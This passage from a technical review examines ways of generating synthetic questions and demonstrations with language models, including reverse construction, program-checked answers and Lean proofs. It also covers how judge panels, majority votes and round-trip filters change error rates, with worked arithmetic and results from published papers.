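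After 1,000 repetitions, a second model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm groups similar questions into eight clusters, and the example with the longest reasoning chain in each cluster becomes a demonstration. The clusters provide variety, and the long chains show the model harder reasoning. With four seed examples, this selection gave 75.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 73.1% for eight examples picked at random. On a puzzle about the colours of objects in a row, it gave 97.3%, compared with 90.0%.

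### How much eight demonstrations prove

To find out which parts of the backward step mattered, Shao and colleagues removed them one at a time and checked the eight demonstrations that each version selected. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Version | Correct demonstrations | Average steps, all examples | Average steps, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8 of 8 | 8.2 | 12.5 |
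| No topic word | 8 of 8 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| No target length | 7 of 8 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| No reasoning chain before the question | 3 of 8 | 5.6 | 12.3 |

Without the draft chain, three of the eight demonstrations (37.5%) were correct. Shao and colleagues report that four of the five faulty ones (80%) were unanswerable, including the question about the 4 × 4 grid. All four had passed the vote in the forward step, so at least two chains had agreed on an answer to each unanswerable question.

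The gap between eight correct and three correct is unlikely to be pure chance (Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03), but its size is very uncertain. Five faults in eight are compatible with a true error rate from 31% to 86%, and no faults in eight with a rate of up to 32%. The eight also weren't chosen at random. Without the draft chain, the selected examples were more than twice as long as the average one, and long examples may go wrong more often. The full method had no faults in its selected eight, but 2 of its 25 randomly chosen examples had errors.

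The standard for "correct" was also fairly lenient. In one demonstration that Shao and colleagues count as correct, the question is the total wall area of an office 20 feet wide, 30 feet long and 10 feet high, with two windows and a door. The answer is 1,000 square feet if the openings count as wall and 916 if they don't. In another, the question is how long five people will take to develop ten ideas each, with no indication of whether they work at the same time. A strict reader would reject both as ambiguous. Drafting a chain supplies the numbers for a question, but the question can still be ambiguous.

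The generator was text-davinci-003, an InstructGPT model from 2022. Newer models probably write fewer unanswerable questions whatever the order. Later work with larger samples supports starting from a solution, but it uses different methods, so it can't confirm the size of this effect.

### Assembling a question from checked parts

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. Its method, CHASE, builds a hard question from easy pieces and checks each piece separately.

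For school mathematics, the pipeline starts with a word problem whose answer is known, such as one in which Jack ends up with 4 pens. GPT-4o-mini writes a new piece, made up of a step that relies on this answer without stating it, such as "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now", and a question about Jill, whose answer is 12. Two other models solve the new piece. If either gets a different answer, the pipeline discards the piece and tries again. The finished problems combine two to eight such pieces. The checkers don't have to solve a long problem, because each new piece is about as easy as the original problem.

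Patel and colleagues reviewed 100 finished CHASE problems by hand and found 7 errors. When they asked a model directly to make seed problems more complex, 34 of 100 were faulty. Chance can't explain the difference, but part of it may come from what counted as an error. The 34 include problems with vague wording, whereas the CHASE problems were checked for correct answers and reasoning. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their problems have awkward wording that may be ambiguous. CHASE also differs from direct prompting in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from starting with a solution and how much from the extra checks.

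The 7% probably overstates how often the construction method produces faulty problems. To make the set harder, Patel and colleagues discarded roughly three-quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which cut about 1,500 problems to 500. A problem with a wrong stored answer tends to be counted as unsolved and kept. If none of the faulty problems were discarded, the error rate before this step was a little over 2%. The directly generated problems went through the same kind of selection, so the selection doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

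Checking the parts of a question separately is least reliable for catching errors in how the parts fit together. Suppose a question says that Jack had 6 pens and gave 2 away, and then says, "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack." Without the word "now", Jill could have 12 pens or 18. A checker that starts from the 4 pens Jack has left will answer 12 and miss the ambiguity.

CHASE also produced questions about sets of documents, with 6 errors in 100. The model writes the question and answer first, then the documents. The errors are mainly answers that omit relevant information in the documents. A checker looks for relevant information that the answer omits, but it has to find every instance in thousands of words.

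All this checking is inexpensive. The 500 mathematics problems cost about $40, or 8 cents each, though running the steps one after another would take around 200 hours.

### Asking for a number that is already known

Another way to be sure of the answer is to reverse a solved question. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hide one number in the question, state the old answer as a fact, and have a model rewrite the question to ask for the hidden number, which becomes the new answer.

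This works only if no other number fits. Take the question "A ball's height in metres after *t* seconds is 20*t* − 5*t*². How high is it after 1 second?" The answer is 15 metres. Hiding the 1 gives "After how many seconds is the ball 15 metres high?", with the stored answer 1. But 3 is also correct, because the ball passes 15 metres after 1 second on its way up and again after 3 seconds on its way down (60 − 45 = 15). A grader given only the stored answer would mark 3 as wrong, and perhaps also the complete answer, "1 and 3". Adding "for the first time" to the question fixes this.

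If the original answer is correct, the hidden number always satisfies the reversed question, but it may not be the only solution. Squares, absolute values, remainders and rounding can turn different inputs into the same result. And if the hidden number never affected the answer, as with the 1 in a story that begins "1 day I went to …", any value satisfies the reversed question.

Zhao and colleagues therefore have a verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, solve each reversed question without seeing the hidden number. The verifier must give a single answer, report that there are several, or report that the text reveals the answer. A program compares a single answer with the hidden number, and if they differ, the pipeline tries again.

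A question can subtly leak a number it is meant to hide. One source problem seats 7 people at a round table so that no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" sit together. If the 3 is hidden, a reader can still find it by counting the names.

Between 93% and 100% of the source problems in each test set led to an accepted question, including 28 of 30 from each of two AIME papers. These figures don't measure how many of the accepted questions are sound. Zhao and colleagues don't report any human check of them, and the same model writes and verifies the questions. If the verifier stopped at *t* = 1 when solving the ball question, its answer would match the hidden number and the faulty question would pass.

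One published example of a reversed question may be faulty. Its stored answer is −1, and a model reached −1 but rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative. The model then gave the original answer, 20. Zhao and colleagues see this as a bias toward the original answer, but the objection could also mean that the reversed question makes little sense.

Inversion can also expose wrong answers in the source. If the stored height of the ball were 25 metres, the reversed question would have no solution, because the ball never rises above 20 metres. Whenever the old answer is wrong, the hidden number can't satisfy the reversed question, so a verifier that solves the question correctly will reject it.

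### Differentiating instead of integrating

Some tasks are much easier in one direction than the other. Differentiating a function only takes fixed rules, but finding an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is a given formula, can take ingenuity. A generator can therefore choose a function, differentiate it, and ask for an antiderivative of the result, with the original function as a correct answer.

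Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, have a small model do this from a seed function. For the seed −1/*x*, one way to proceed is to multiply by sin(ln|*x*|), which gives

*F*(*x*) = −sin(ln|*x*|) / *x*

The product rule then gives the derivative

*f*(*x*) = (sin(ln|*x*|) − cos(ln|*x*|)) / *x*²

The question, one of their published examples, asks for the integral of *f*. Few people would guess from the formula that it began as −1/*x*, but the answer was known from the start.

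The model writes both *F* and *f*, and it often gets the differentiation wrong. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, differentiates *F*, and the pipeline accepts the pair only if the result equals *f*. At the start of reinforcement learning, 30.6% of the pairs passed, and at the end about a quarter still failed. The order of writing therefore isn't enough by itself, and the SymPy check is needed to remove many faulty pairs. Having SymPy compute *f* from *F* would have removed this kind of error altogether.

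A pair that passes the check is correct, which a judge's approval can't guarantee. But the check doesn't test whether the question is worth having. In a validation run, 6.6% of the model's antiderivatives were copies of the seed.

Most of mathematics has no equivalent of differentiation, so outside calculus Lai and colleagues relied on a model to judge each problem and solution. Even when a problem is valid, a condition added to make it harder may make it easier. In one of their published examples, the model added the condition *a*/13 = *b*/15 to a question about a triangle, where *a* and *b* are two of the sides. The original conditions already implied this ratio. By the law of tangents, the requested quantity equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so stating the ratio gives the answer, −1/14, almost immediately.

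### Letting a program define the answer

Code offers similar certainty for a much wider range of tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. Because the answer comes from running the program, the model can't get it wrong.

Each combination of program, input and output can produce three kinds of task. In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input. In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes the program.

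Before accepting a task, the pipeline checks that the program runs without errors, returns something, uses no forbidden packages, and gives the same output on two runs. Two runs are a weak test of consistency on their own, since a program that flipped a coin would pass half the time. Zhao and colleagues chose two to save computing time.

Abduction has the same difficulty as the ball question, because several inputs can lead to one output. But a question doesn't need a unique answer if a program can test any proposed one. The grader runs the program on the solver's input and accepts the input if the output matches. If the program computes 20*t* − 5*t*² and the output is 15, both 1 and 3 are accepted. *ReverseMath* has to reject a question with two solutions because its grader compares answers with a single stored number.

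Induction is less secure, because a question can be faulty even when all its outputs are correct. Suppose the solver sees that 1 gives 2 and that 2 gives 4. The program might double its input or raise 2 to the power of its input. The grader also tests the solver's program on hidden pairs, and for an input of 3 the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 8. The description is supposed to settle which rule is meant, but the model writes it and the pipeline doesn't constrain it. If the program doubles its input and the description mentions powers of 2, a solver that follows the description will fail.

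### What a hard check does not cover

A hard check verifies a formal object, such as a formula, a program or a proof, but not the words around it. For example, a generator might write the program 3 × 4 + 2, which returns 14, and then write the question "Three boxes each hold 4 pens and 2 rubbers. How many things are in the boxes?", whose answer is 18.

The gap remains even when the hard check is as strict as possible. In *TheoremForge*, Tao and Xu (2026) had models translate 2,000 mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and then try to prove the results. Lean accepted proofs for 289 problems (14.45%). A panel of models compared the formal statements with the originals and judged that only 252 of the 289 meant the same thing. By the panel's judgment, then, about 13% of the accepted proofs were valid proofs of the wrong statement.

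For a simpler pipeline, with one specialised model to translate and one to prove, the figures were 251 and 172, so the share was 31%. The full pipeline also has a model compare each translation with the original before any proof is attempted. That probably accounts for some of the improvement, though the pipelines differ in other ways. The panel's verdicts are also models' opinions, and Tao and Xu note that the comparison doesn't guarantee a correct translation.

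Mistranslations may also be more common among proved statements than among unproved ones, because a mistake can make a hard theorem easy. If a translation contains two contradictory conditions, any conclusion follows from them. A translation can also look like the original but use different arithmetic. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

The methods therefore differ mainly in how much wording lies between the certified object and the question:

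| Method | What construction or computation settles | Check on the wording | Fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Nothing for certain, but a draft solution supplies the numbers | At least two of three new chains agree | Missing facts or a second reading that the chains overlook |
| Patel and colleagues, word problems | The answer to the seed problem | Two other models solve each new piece | An unclear link between pieces |
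| Zhao and colleagues, *ReverseMath* | The hidden number fits, if the source and the rewriting are right | One model looks for leaks and further solutions | A second solution that the model misses |
| Lai and colleagues, integrals | The derivative of the answer equals the formula in the question | Not needed | A trivial or copied question |
| Zhao and colleagues, *Absolute Zero*, deduction and abduction | The program's output | Not needed | A program whose output can change between runs |
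| Same, induction | The outputs for all the inputs | None | A description of a different program |
| Tao and Xu | The proof of the formal statement | Models compare it with the original | A statement that means something else |

The integrals and the first two code tasks are the safest because the formula or program is itself the question. Word problems require translating it into words, but that translation can be tested by translating the words back. Patel and colleagues did this for the programming tasks in CHASE. One model wrote a function and a description of what it should do. A different model then wrote its own version from the description and the necessary helper functions, without seeing the original function. They kept the task only if that version passed the same tests.

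If the description omits a requirement, the second model will probably write different code and fail the tests. This check can miss an omission if both models fill the gap with the same assumption, or if the tests don't cover the case where the two versions differ. But when Patel and colleagues manually checked whether the code matched its description, they found only 3 errors in 100 tasks. The same approach would suit the question about boxes of pens and rubbers. A second model that saw only the question would probably write 3 × (4 + 2), and its answer of 18 wouldn't match the stored 14.

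## Filtering and what it does to the error rate

Careful construction still leaves some faulty examples. Patel and colleagues, for instance, found that 7 in 100 word problems in CHASE were faulty. Most pipelines therefore also filter what they generate. The error rate after filtering depends on three numbers: the share of examples that are faulty before filtering (*e*), the chance that a faulty example passes the filter (*b*) and the chance that a good one passes (*g*).

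### How a filter changes the odds

Of all the examples generated, a share *eb* is faulty and passes, and a share (1 − *e*)*g* is good and passes. The error rate after filtering is the faulty part of everything that passes:

error rate after filtering = *eb* / (*eb* + (1 − *e*)*g*)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 examples are faulty, and a filter passes 25% of the faulty ones and 80% of the good ones. It keeps 50 faulty examples and 640 good ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to 50/690, or 7.2%.

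The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of faulty examples for each good one:

odds after = odds before × *b*/*g*

Here the odds before filtering are 200/800, or 0.25. The ratio *b*/*g* is 0.25/0.80, or 0.31, and the odds after filtering are 0.078, or 50/640.

A filter lowers the error rate only if *b*, the share of faulty examples it passes, is smaller than *g*, the share of good examples it passes. If it discards examples at random, *b* equals *g* and the error rate stays the same, however many it discards. If *b* is larger than *g*, filtering raises the error rate. In one case of repeated training, an agreement filter raised the share of invalid questions. The ratio of *b* to *g* doesn't measure how many good examples are lost. A filter that passes 10% of faulty examples and 20% of good ones halves the odds that a remaining example is faulty. So does a filter that passes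 50% of faulty examples and all the good ones, but the first filter discards 80% of the good examples.

If most of a set is wrong, even a very good filter can leave more wrong items than correct ones. In *Noise or Nuance* (2025), a language model produced facts for a database, and only 10.1% of them were correct. Filtering with a judge raised that to 43.8% and lost almost none of the correct facts. By the formula, the judge passed about 98% of the correct facts and 14% of the wrong ones, which cut the ratio of wrong facts to correct ones to about a seventh. More than half of the remaining facts were still wrong because the original set had nearly nine wrong facts for each correct one.

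### What more judges add

Shen and colleagues combined the votes of several judges, each of which applied the five checks to ValiMath's 2,147 questions. The table shows what remains when a question needs a given number of votes to pass. The ratios and error rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Rule for passing | Valid questions kept | Invalid questions kept | Error rate | *b*/*g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
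| No filter | 1,299 | 848 | 39.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 accepts | 895 | 137 | 13.3% | 0.23 |
| Either of two judges accepts | 1,029 | 208 | 16.8% | 0.31 |
| Both of two accept | 815 | 95 | 10.4% | 0.18 |
| Any of three accepts | 1,130 | 311 | 21.6% | 0.42 |
| At least two of three accept | 987 | 158 | 13.8% | 0.25 |
| All of three accept (with a different third judge) | 799 | 75 | 8.6% | 0.14 |
| All of four accept | 696 | 59 | 7.8% | 0.13 |
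| All of five accept | 660 | 54 | 7.6% | 0.13 |

DeepSeek-R1 alone passes 16% of the invalid questions and 69% of the valid ones, which cuts the error rate by two-thirds, to 137 of 1,032. Requiring all five judges to pass a question lowers it to 54 of 714 but keeps only half of the valid questions. Adding the fifth judge is especially wasteful, since it removes only 5 more invalid questions but 36 more valid ones. Requiring two votes out of three may suit someone short of data, because it keeps 92 more valid questions than DeepSeek-R1 alone at about the same error rate.

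We can apply the same ratio to a cleaner set. If 10% of the questions are faulty, the odds that a question is faulty are 1/9, and DeepSeek-R1 would lower them to 0.026, an error rate of about 2.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would pass 16 of the 100 faulty ones and 620 of the 900 good ones, so it would discard 280 good questions to remove 84 faulty ones. These figures assume that the judge behaves on the new set as it did on ValiMath, which needs to be checked separately.

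All five judges accepted 54 of the 848 invalid questions. If they had made their mistakes independently, only about two would have passed, given each judge's error rate. DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest of the five and accepted 16% of invalid questions. Five independent judges with that error rate would all accept an invalid question with a probability of 0.16⁵, or about 1 in 10,000, so probably none of the 848 would pass.

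The overlap already appears with two judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second judge, accepted 166 of the 848 invalid questions (20%), but 95 of the 137 that DeepSeek-R1 had also accepted (69%). Gemini's ratio is 0.27 when it is used alone, close to DeepSeek-R1's, but rises to 0.76 on questions DeepSeek-R1 has already accepted. Adding Gemini therefore lowers the remaining odds that a question is invalid by only about a quarter. The two models come from different companies, so the overlap is probably because some faults are hard for any model to detect. A few of the 54 may also be valid questions that the human experts labelled wrongly.

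One advantage of shared verdicts is that the five judges kept 660 of the valid questions. If they had decided independently, they would have kept only about 375.

Newer models share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges:

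effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, *ρ* is 0.56 and the effective number is 1.4. For ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each, *ρ* is 0.21 and the effective number is 3.5.

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak open judges to six strong ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three strong judges above.

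Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Unanimous verdicts were therefore 90.9% accurate, whereas independent judges would have reached 99.99%. The test was hard because Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and took the majority of 100 people as the truth. Weighting the judges' votes by their accuracy, or by estimates of their typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

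A panel is therefore best treated as a single filter, with one *b* and one *g* measured for the whole panel on labelled examples. Multiplying the judges' separate ratios will make the panel look much better than it is.

### Majority vote as a filter

A majority vote on a question's answer supplies a label and filters at the same time, because a question without a majority gets no label. Suppose that a model answers each question three times and is right 70% of the time. The chance that at least two of the three answers are right is

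0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

so 78.4% of the questions get a right majority. What happens to the other 21.6% depends on the wrong answers. If wrong answers never coincide, none of these questions has a majority. The pipeline discards them all, and every label it stores is right. If wrong answers always coincide, every one of these questions gets a wrong label. The error rate is then 21.6%, which isn't a great improvement on the 30% from a single answer.

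Most real cases lie in between. If each question has three options and wrong answers split evenly between the two wrong ones, about 12% of the questions get a wrong label and 9% get no label, so 13% of the stored labels are wrong. Wrong answers to open questions can vary more, unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. If it instead always solves the same 70% of the questions and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the others, its three answers always agree. The vote then removes nothing, and 30% of the labels are wrong.

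*Tempo-Zero* shows how bad this can get. It generates videos with programs, which also supply the true answers to multiple-choice questions about them. Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered each question eight times. The table shows the results that majority voting would have produced on the resulting 7,420 groups of answers.

| Result of the vote | Share of groups |
|---|---|
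| Right label | 38.7% |
| Wrong label, though at least one of the eight answers was right | 26.3% |
| Wrong label, with all eight answers the same | 14.8% |
| Wrong label, with the eight answers split between wrong options | 11.4% |
| Tie, so no label | 8.8% |

Voting would have mislabelled 52.5% of the groups. With ties left out, 58% of the stored labels would have been wrong. Requiring all eight answers to agree would still have kept the 14.8% of groups in which all eight were wrong in the same way. That share was 21.3% for the smaller model and 8.3% for the larger one.

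These conditions made it hard for a majority vote to pick the right answer. On a separate set of 128 videos, the larger model was right only 25.9% of the time before training and 42.8% after. The training also favoured questions the model sometimes got wrong. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes a wrong majority more likely.

With a strong model and a suitable task, a vote does much better, but extra samples soon add little. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1's solutions vote on the outputs of 500 programming tasks whose true outputs they knew. The vote was right 94.4% of the time with four solutions, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with sixteen. If the solutions' mistakes had been independent, sixteen votes would have eliminated almost all of them. On the tasks from one site, CodeChef, accuracy was 92.8% with either four or sixteen solutions. In another test,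 replacing two of four solutions with a second model's gained 2.6 points, so adding a different model helped more than adding samples.

### Sending a question on a round trip

*Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) introduced another kind of agreement filter, for questions about a text. One model picks a short answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a passage about baseball. A second model writes a question to fit that answer, such as "When did the Red Sox first go to the World Series?" A third model answers the question using the passage, without seeing the chosen answer. The pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers match.

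This filter kept 2.4 million questions from 8 million passages in one version and 3.2 million in another. Alberti and colleagues checked 46 kept examples and 44 discarded ones by hand, and found that 39% of the kept examples were correct, compared with 16% of the discarded ones. These figures suggest that the filter passed about a quarter to a third of the faulty examples and a little over half of the good ones. The ratio *b*/*g* is therefore roughly one half, and the error rate fell from about 76% to 61%. The sample is small and the models are very old, but the same calculation works for any filter if people have sampled both what it kept and what it discarded.

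Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, measured the effect by training a model on the questions and testing it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The score is the share of the model's answers that exactly match the reference answer.

| Who picked the answers | Filter | Questions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 42,472 | 83.4% |
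| People | Round trip | 24,310 | 84.0% |
| People | Two questions per answer, then round trip | 47,772 | 85.6% |
| A model | None | 229,297 | 79.1% |
| A model | Round trip | 93,866 | 86.3% |
| A model | Two questions per answer, then round trip | 184,992 | 87.1% |

Filtering raised the score by 7.2 points when a model picked the answers, but by only 0.6 points when people picked them. This fits the formula, since sensible answers leave fewer faults to remove, while the filter still threw away 43% of the questions. A second, weaker model trained on the questions with human-picked answers scored 79.0% without filtering and 76.5% with it.

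Puri and colleagues made up for the loss by writing two questions for each answer and filtering them separately, so that a good answer had a second chance of being kept. A filtering model with 1.2 billion parameters kept 28% more of the questions with model-picked answers than one with 345 million, and the score was 1.2 points higher. Puri and colleagues suggest that the larger model could answer more of the valid questions, which means a higher *g*. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends filtering with a different model from the one being trained, preferably a stronger one.

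The benefit is less clear when a model checks its own questions. Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, had GPT-4 write passages, questions and answers on three subjects, then filter the questions by answering them again. They trained a small model on the filtered and unfiltered data, using two prompts for each subject. Filtering raised the exact-match score in two of the six comparisons, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. The technical support scores are all multiples of a ninth, which suggests a tiny test set, so they mean little. On the largest set, about website privacy policies, both filtered versions did slightly worse. GPT-4 may have made few mistakes that it could catch by answering again, in which case the filter mostly removed good questions.

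### Rules for known faults

A fixed rule uses the fewest resources of any filter, and for some faults it also works best. For example, after checking 150 tasks by hand, Wu and colleagues added a rule to X-Coder that rejects tasks with wrongly empty expected outputs, the pattern behind 94% of the wrong outputs.

If the 94% holds for whole tasks and the rule removes no good ones, *b* is 0.06 and *g* is 1. The share of tasks with wrong expected outputs would then fall from 12.7% to about 0.9%, with very little computation. None of the panels of judges for ValiMath came close to that ratio of *b* to *g*. Checking a fresh sample of the final set would show whether the rule works this well, and whether faults remain that were too rare to show up in the first 150 tasks.

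A filtering rule covers only the fault it describes, and somebody has to find the pattern first by reading rejected examples. A rule about empty outputs, for example, would not have found an impossible triangle.

A filtering rule can also seem to help when the improvement came from something else. Puri and colleagues trained their generator to put a marker before and after each question, and dropped any output that lacked one. The number of questions fell by only 72, from 42,486 to 42,414, yet the score of a model trained on them rose from 75.5% to 80.7%. Removing so few questions can hardly explain a gain of five points, so learning to mark where a question ends probably improved the questions that remained.

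### What else a filter removes

Most filters also discard good examples, often of the same kinds. Agreement filters discard difficult questions most often. Suppose that every question in a set is valid, and that each attempt succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half and 40% of the time on the hard half. Suppose also that wrong answers never coincide. With three attempts each, 97% of the easy questions get a majority but only 35% of the hard ones do, so the share of hard questions falls from 50% to 27%. Filters that treat a strong solver's failure as a sign of a faulty task probably have the same effect.

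A judge that only reads the question may distort the mix of questions less, because it doesn't always have to solve the problem. Shen and colleagues compared ValiMath's valid questions with the questions that passed their five checks and reported only minor shifts in subject and difficulty.

Some filters remove valid questions on purpose. *Tempo-Zero* drops a question if its answer stays the same both when the program reverses the events in the video and when it shuffles them, because the question then doesn't test whether a model follows the order of events. This rule removed 9% of the questions overall, but 34% of those about the number of events and 36% of those about a largest or smallest value. Anyone who wanted a model to count would need to make up for the lost counting questions.

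Filtering can discard many good examples. In *RARE* (2026), which generates questions about financial, legal and patent documents, researchers checked 120 questions that a model's filter had passed and 120 that it had rejected. Twelve of the passed questions were faulty, and 59 of the rejected ones were sound. *RARE* justifies this loss on the grounds that a flawed question harms a test more than losing a good one does. That is reasonable for a test, where a few hundred good questions may be enough, but in a training set the loss can outweigh the gain. In *ALoFTRAG* (2025), a model rated its own questions and answers from 0 to 10, and the pipeline dropped any example rated below 8. Models trained on the filtered set did worse in most cases, so the paper treats the filter as optional.

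A stricter filter can make training data more accurate without improving the model trained on it. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge each of its own solutions to logic puzzles several times, and kept a verdict only if a set share of the votes supported it. Raising that share made the verdicts more accurate, but the model trained on them did not improve correspondingly. In the third round of training, required shares of 50%, 60% and 70% led to accuracies of 44.1%, 42.5% and 40.4%. In the second round, 60% had worked best. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they give no reason to set the required share as high as possible.

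Faulty examples can be repaired instead of discarded. In *TarGEN* (Gupta, Scaria and colleagues, 2023), a model reviewed the labels it had given to generated classification items and changed those it judged to be wrong. A model trained on the corrected items scored 5.9% higher on average than one trained on the originals. Relabelling keeps hard examples in the set, but it works only if the question is valid and the second answer is more reliable than the first.

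Selecting examples after filtering can change the error rate again. If someone picks the most complex examples as demonstrations, as Shao and colleagues did, those may have a higher error rate than the filtered set as a whole.

### An order of work

Filters are best applied in order of how much compute they need, so that the most demanding ones process the fewest examples. *DRAGOn* (2025), which generates questions from news articles, follows this order. It checks the language first, then the names and facts in each question, and finally uses a model to judge what is left.

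Cheap rules should therefore come first. They remove duplicates, bad formatting, leaked answers and any pattern that an earlier hand check has revealed.

The next step is to run hard checks wherever the task allows them, such as running the code, differentiating the formula or recomputing the answer from what the solver will see. *Tempo-Zero* recomputes answers from the sampled frames, because the model is given only some frames of each video. If a program records three events but the frames show only two, the stored answer of 3 is wrong for the model. This check removed 403 of 49,525 questions (0.8%), but 2.1% of those about the longest and busiest videos.

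Judges and votes then look for the faults that computation can't find, such as missing conditions and ambiguous wording. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the generator. A second judge is worth adding only if it catches enough of what the first one misses.

Each stage multiplies the odds that an example is faulty by that stage's ratio, provided the ratio was measured on examples that reached the stage. Suppose 20% of a set is faulty, so the odds are 0.25. If the ratios of the rules, the hard checks and the judge are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the odds fall to 0.125, then 0.05, then 0.025, and the final error rate is 2.4%. A judge will usually have a better ratio on unfiltered examples than on those that reach it after the other stages, because those stages have already removed the obvious faults.

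The last step is to check by hand a fresh random sample of what the filters kept. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports one such check. After filtering out ambiguous pairs of questions, the researchers generated new pairs, and a person read 100 that the filter would keep. Two were ambiguous, a rate of 2.0% (95% interval 0.6% to 7.0%).

Checking some rejected examples too is useful because it shows how many good ones the filter discards, but the two samples need separate rates. *RARE* reports that only 4.2% of 480 checked items were faulty ones that its two filters had missed. But the filters had rejected half of those items, so only the other 240 could contain misses. Of these, 20 were faulty, so anyone who uses the questions should expect an error rate of about 8%.

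## How much faulty demonstrations matter

Suppose the question in a demonstration is how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 4, and the solution is "3 × 4 = 14, so the answer is 14". A model might pick up only the format (a short calculation that ends in a number), the kind of task (a school word problem) or the method (multiplying the number of boxes by the pens per box). The error does harm only if the model also picks up the claim that 3 × 4 is 14, and most models can already multiply 3 by 4 correctly.

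If the solution instead reads "3 + 4 = 7", the sum is right, but a model that imitates the method will add when it should multiply. How much an error matters therefore depends on which part of a demonstration the model uses.

### Random labels and invalid steps

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues gave the demonstrations for classification tasks random labels and found that accuracy barely fell. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *SELF-ICL* that the kind of input, the set of possible labels and the format did matter in that study.

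Boshi Wang and colleagues similarly found in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) that worked solutions with invalid reasoning kept roughly 80% to 90% of the performance of sound ones. The relevance of the steps to the question and a sensible order mattered much more than whether the reasoning was valid.

Random labels are a mild test, though. If a film review gets "positive" or "negative" at random, the label is right half the time, and the model has already learned what both words mean. Chen and colleagues also point to two later findings that limit the result. Models tend to copy the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the real question (the copying effect). Some models can follow demonstrations that contradict what they learned in training, so a capable model may follow wrong labels that don't affect a weaker one.

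### Demonstrations that a model writes for itself

The copying effect is a particular risk when a model writes its own demonstrations, because it usually writes them to resemble the question it has to answer. Li, Wang and Li (2023) tested one such method, SEC, in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*. The model is given the real question, writes a few similar ones with solutions, and then uses these as demonstrations when answering the original.

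With GPT-3.5, SEC scored 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 77.4% for human-written demonstrations and 73.4% for step-by-step reasoning without any. On MATH, the scores were 33.5%, 31.2% and 31.7%. Self-written demonstrations therefore did about as well as human-written ones, even though many were faulty. Li and colleagues checked the five demonstrations behind 20 right and 20 wrong answers on GSM8K by hand:

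| Final answer | All five correct | 1–2 faulty | 3–4 faulty | All five faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Between 25% and 29% of the demonstrations behind right answers were faulty, compared with 56% to 68% of those behind wrong answers. The gap between 13 and 2 is very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.001). SEC got 77% of the whole test right, so the counts imply that it was right about 96% of the time when all five demonstrations were correct, and about 57% of the time when at least one was faulty.

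The faults may not have caused the wrong answers, because a hard question leads the model to write hard demonstrations, and it may then make mistakes in both. A second manual check supports this explanation. For 20 questions that GPT-3.5 got right with its own demonstrations but wrong with human-written ones, only 5 of the self-written sets were entirely correct, far fewer than the 13 in 20 for right answers in general. For 20 questions with the opposite result, 2 sets were entirely correct, but chance could easily explain the difference between 5 and 2.

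Many of the faults in demonstrations that preceded right answers were also shallow. Sometimes the solution was correct, but the pipeline had rounded its answer to a whole number. Other demonstrations had an arithmetic slip, or a question with missing or contradictory conditions. Across the two checks, 15 right answers followed at least three faulty demonstrations, but only 4 of them followed at least three with flawed logic. This fits the idea that the model uses the demonstrations' method but not their numbers. Testing that idea would require the same breakdown for wrong answers, which Li and colleagues don't give.

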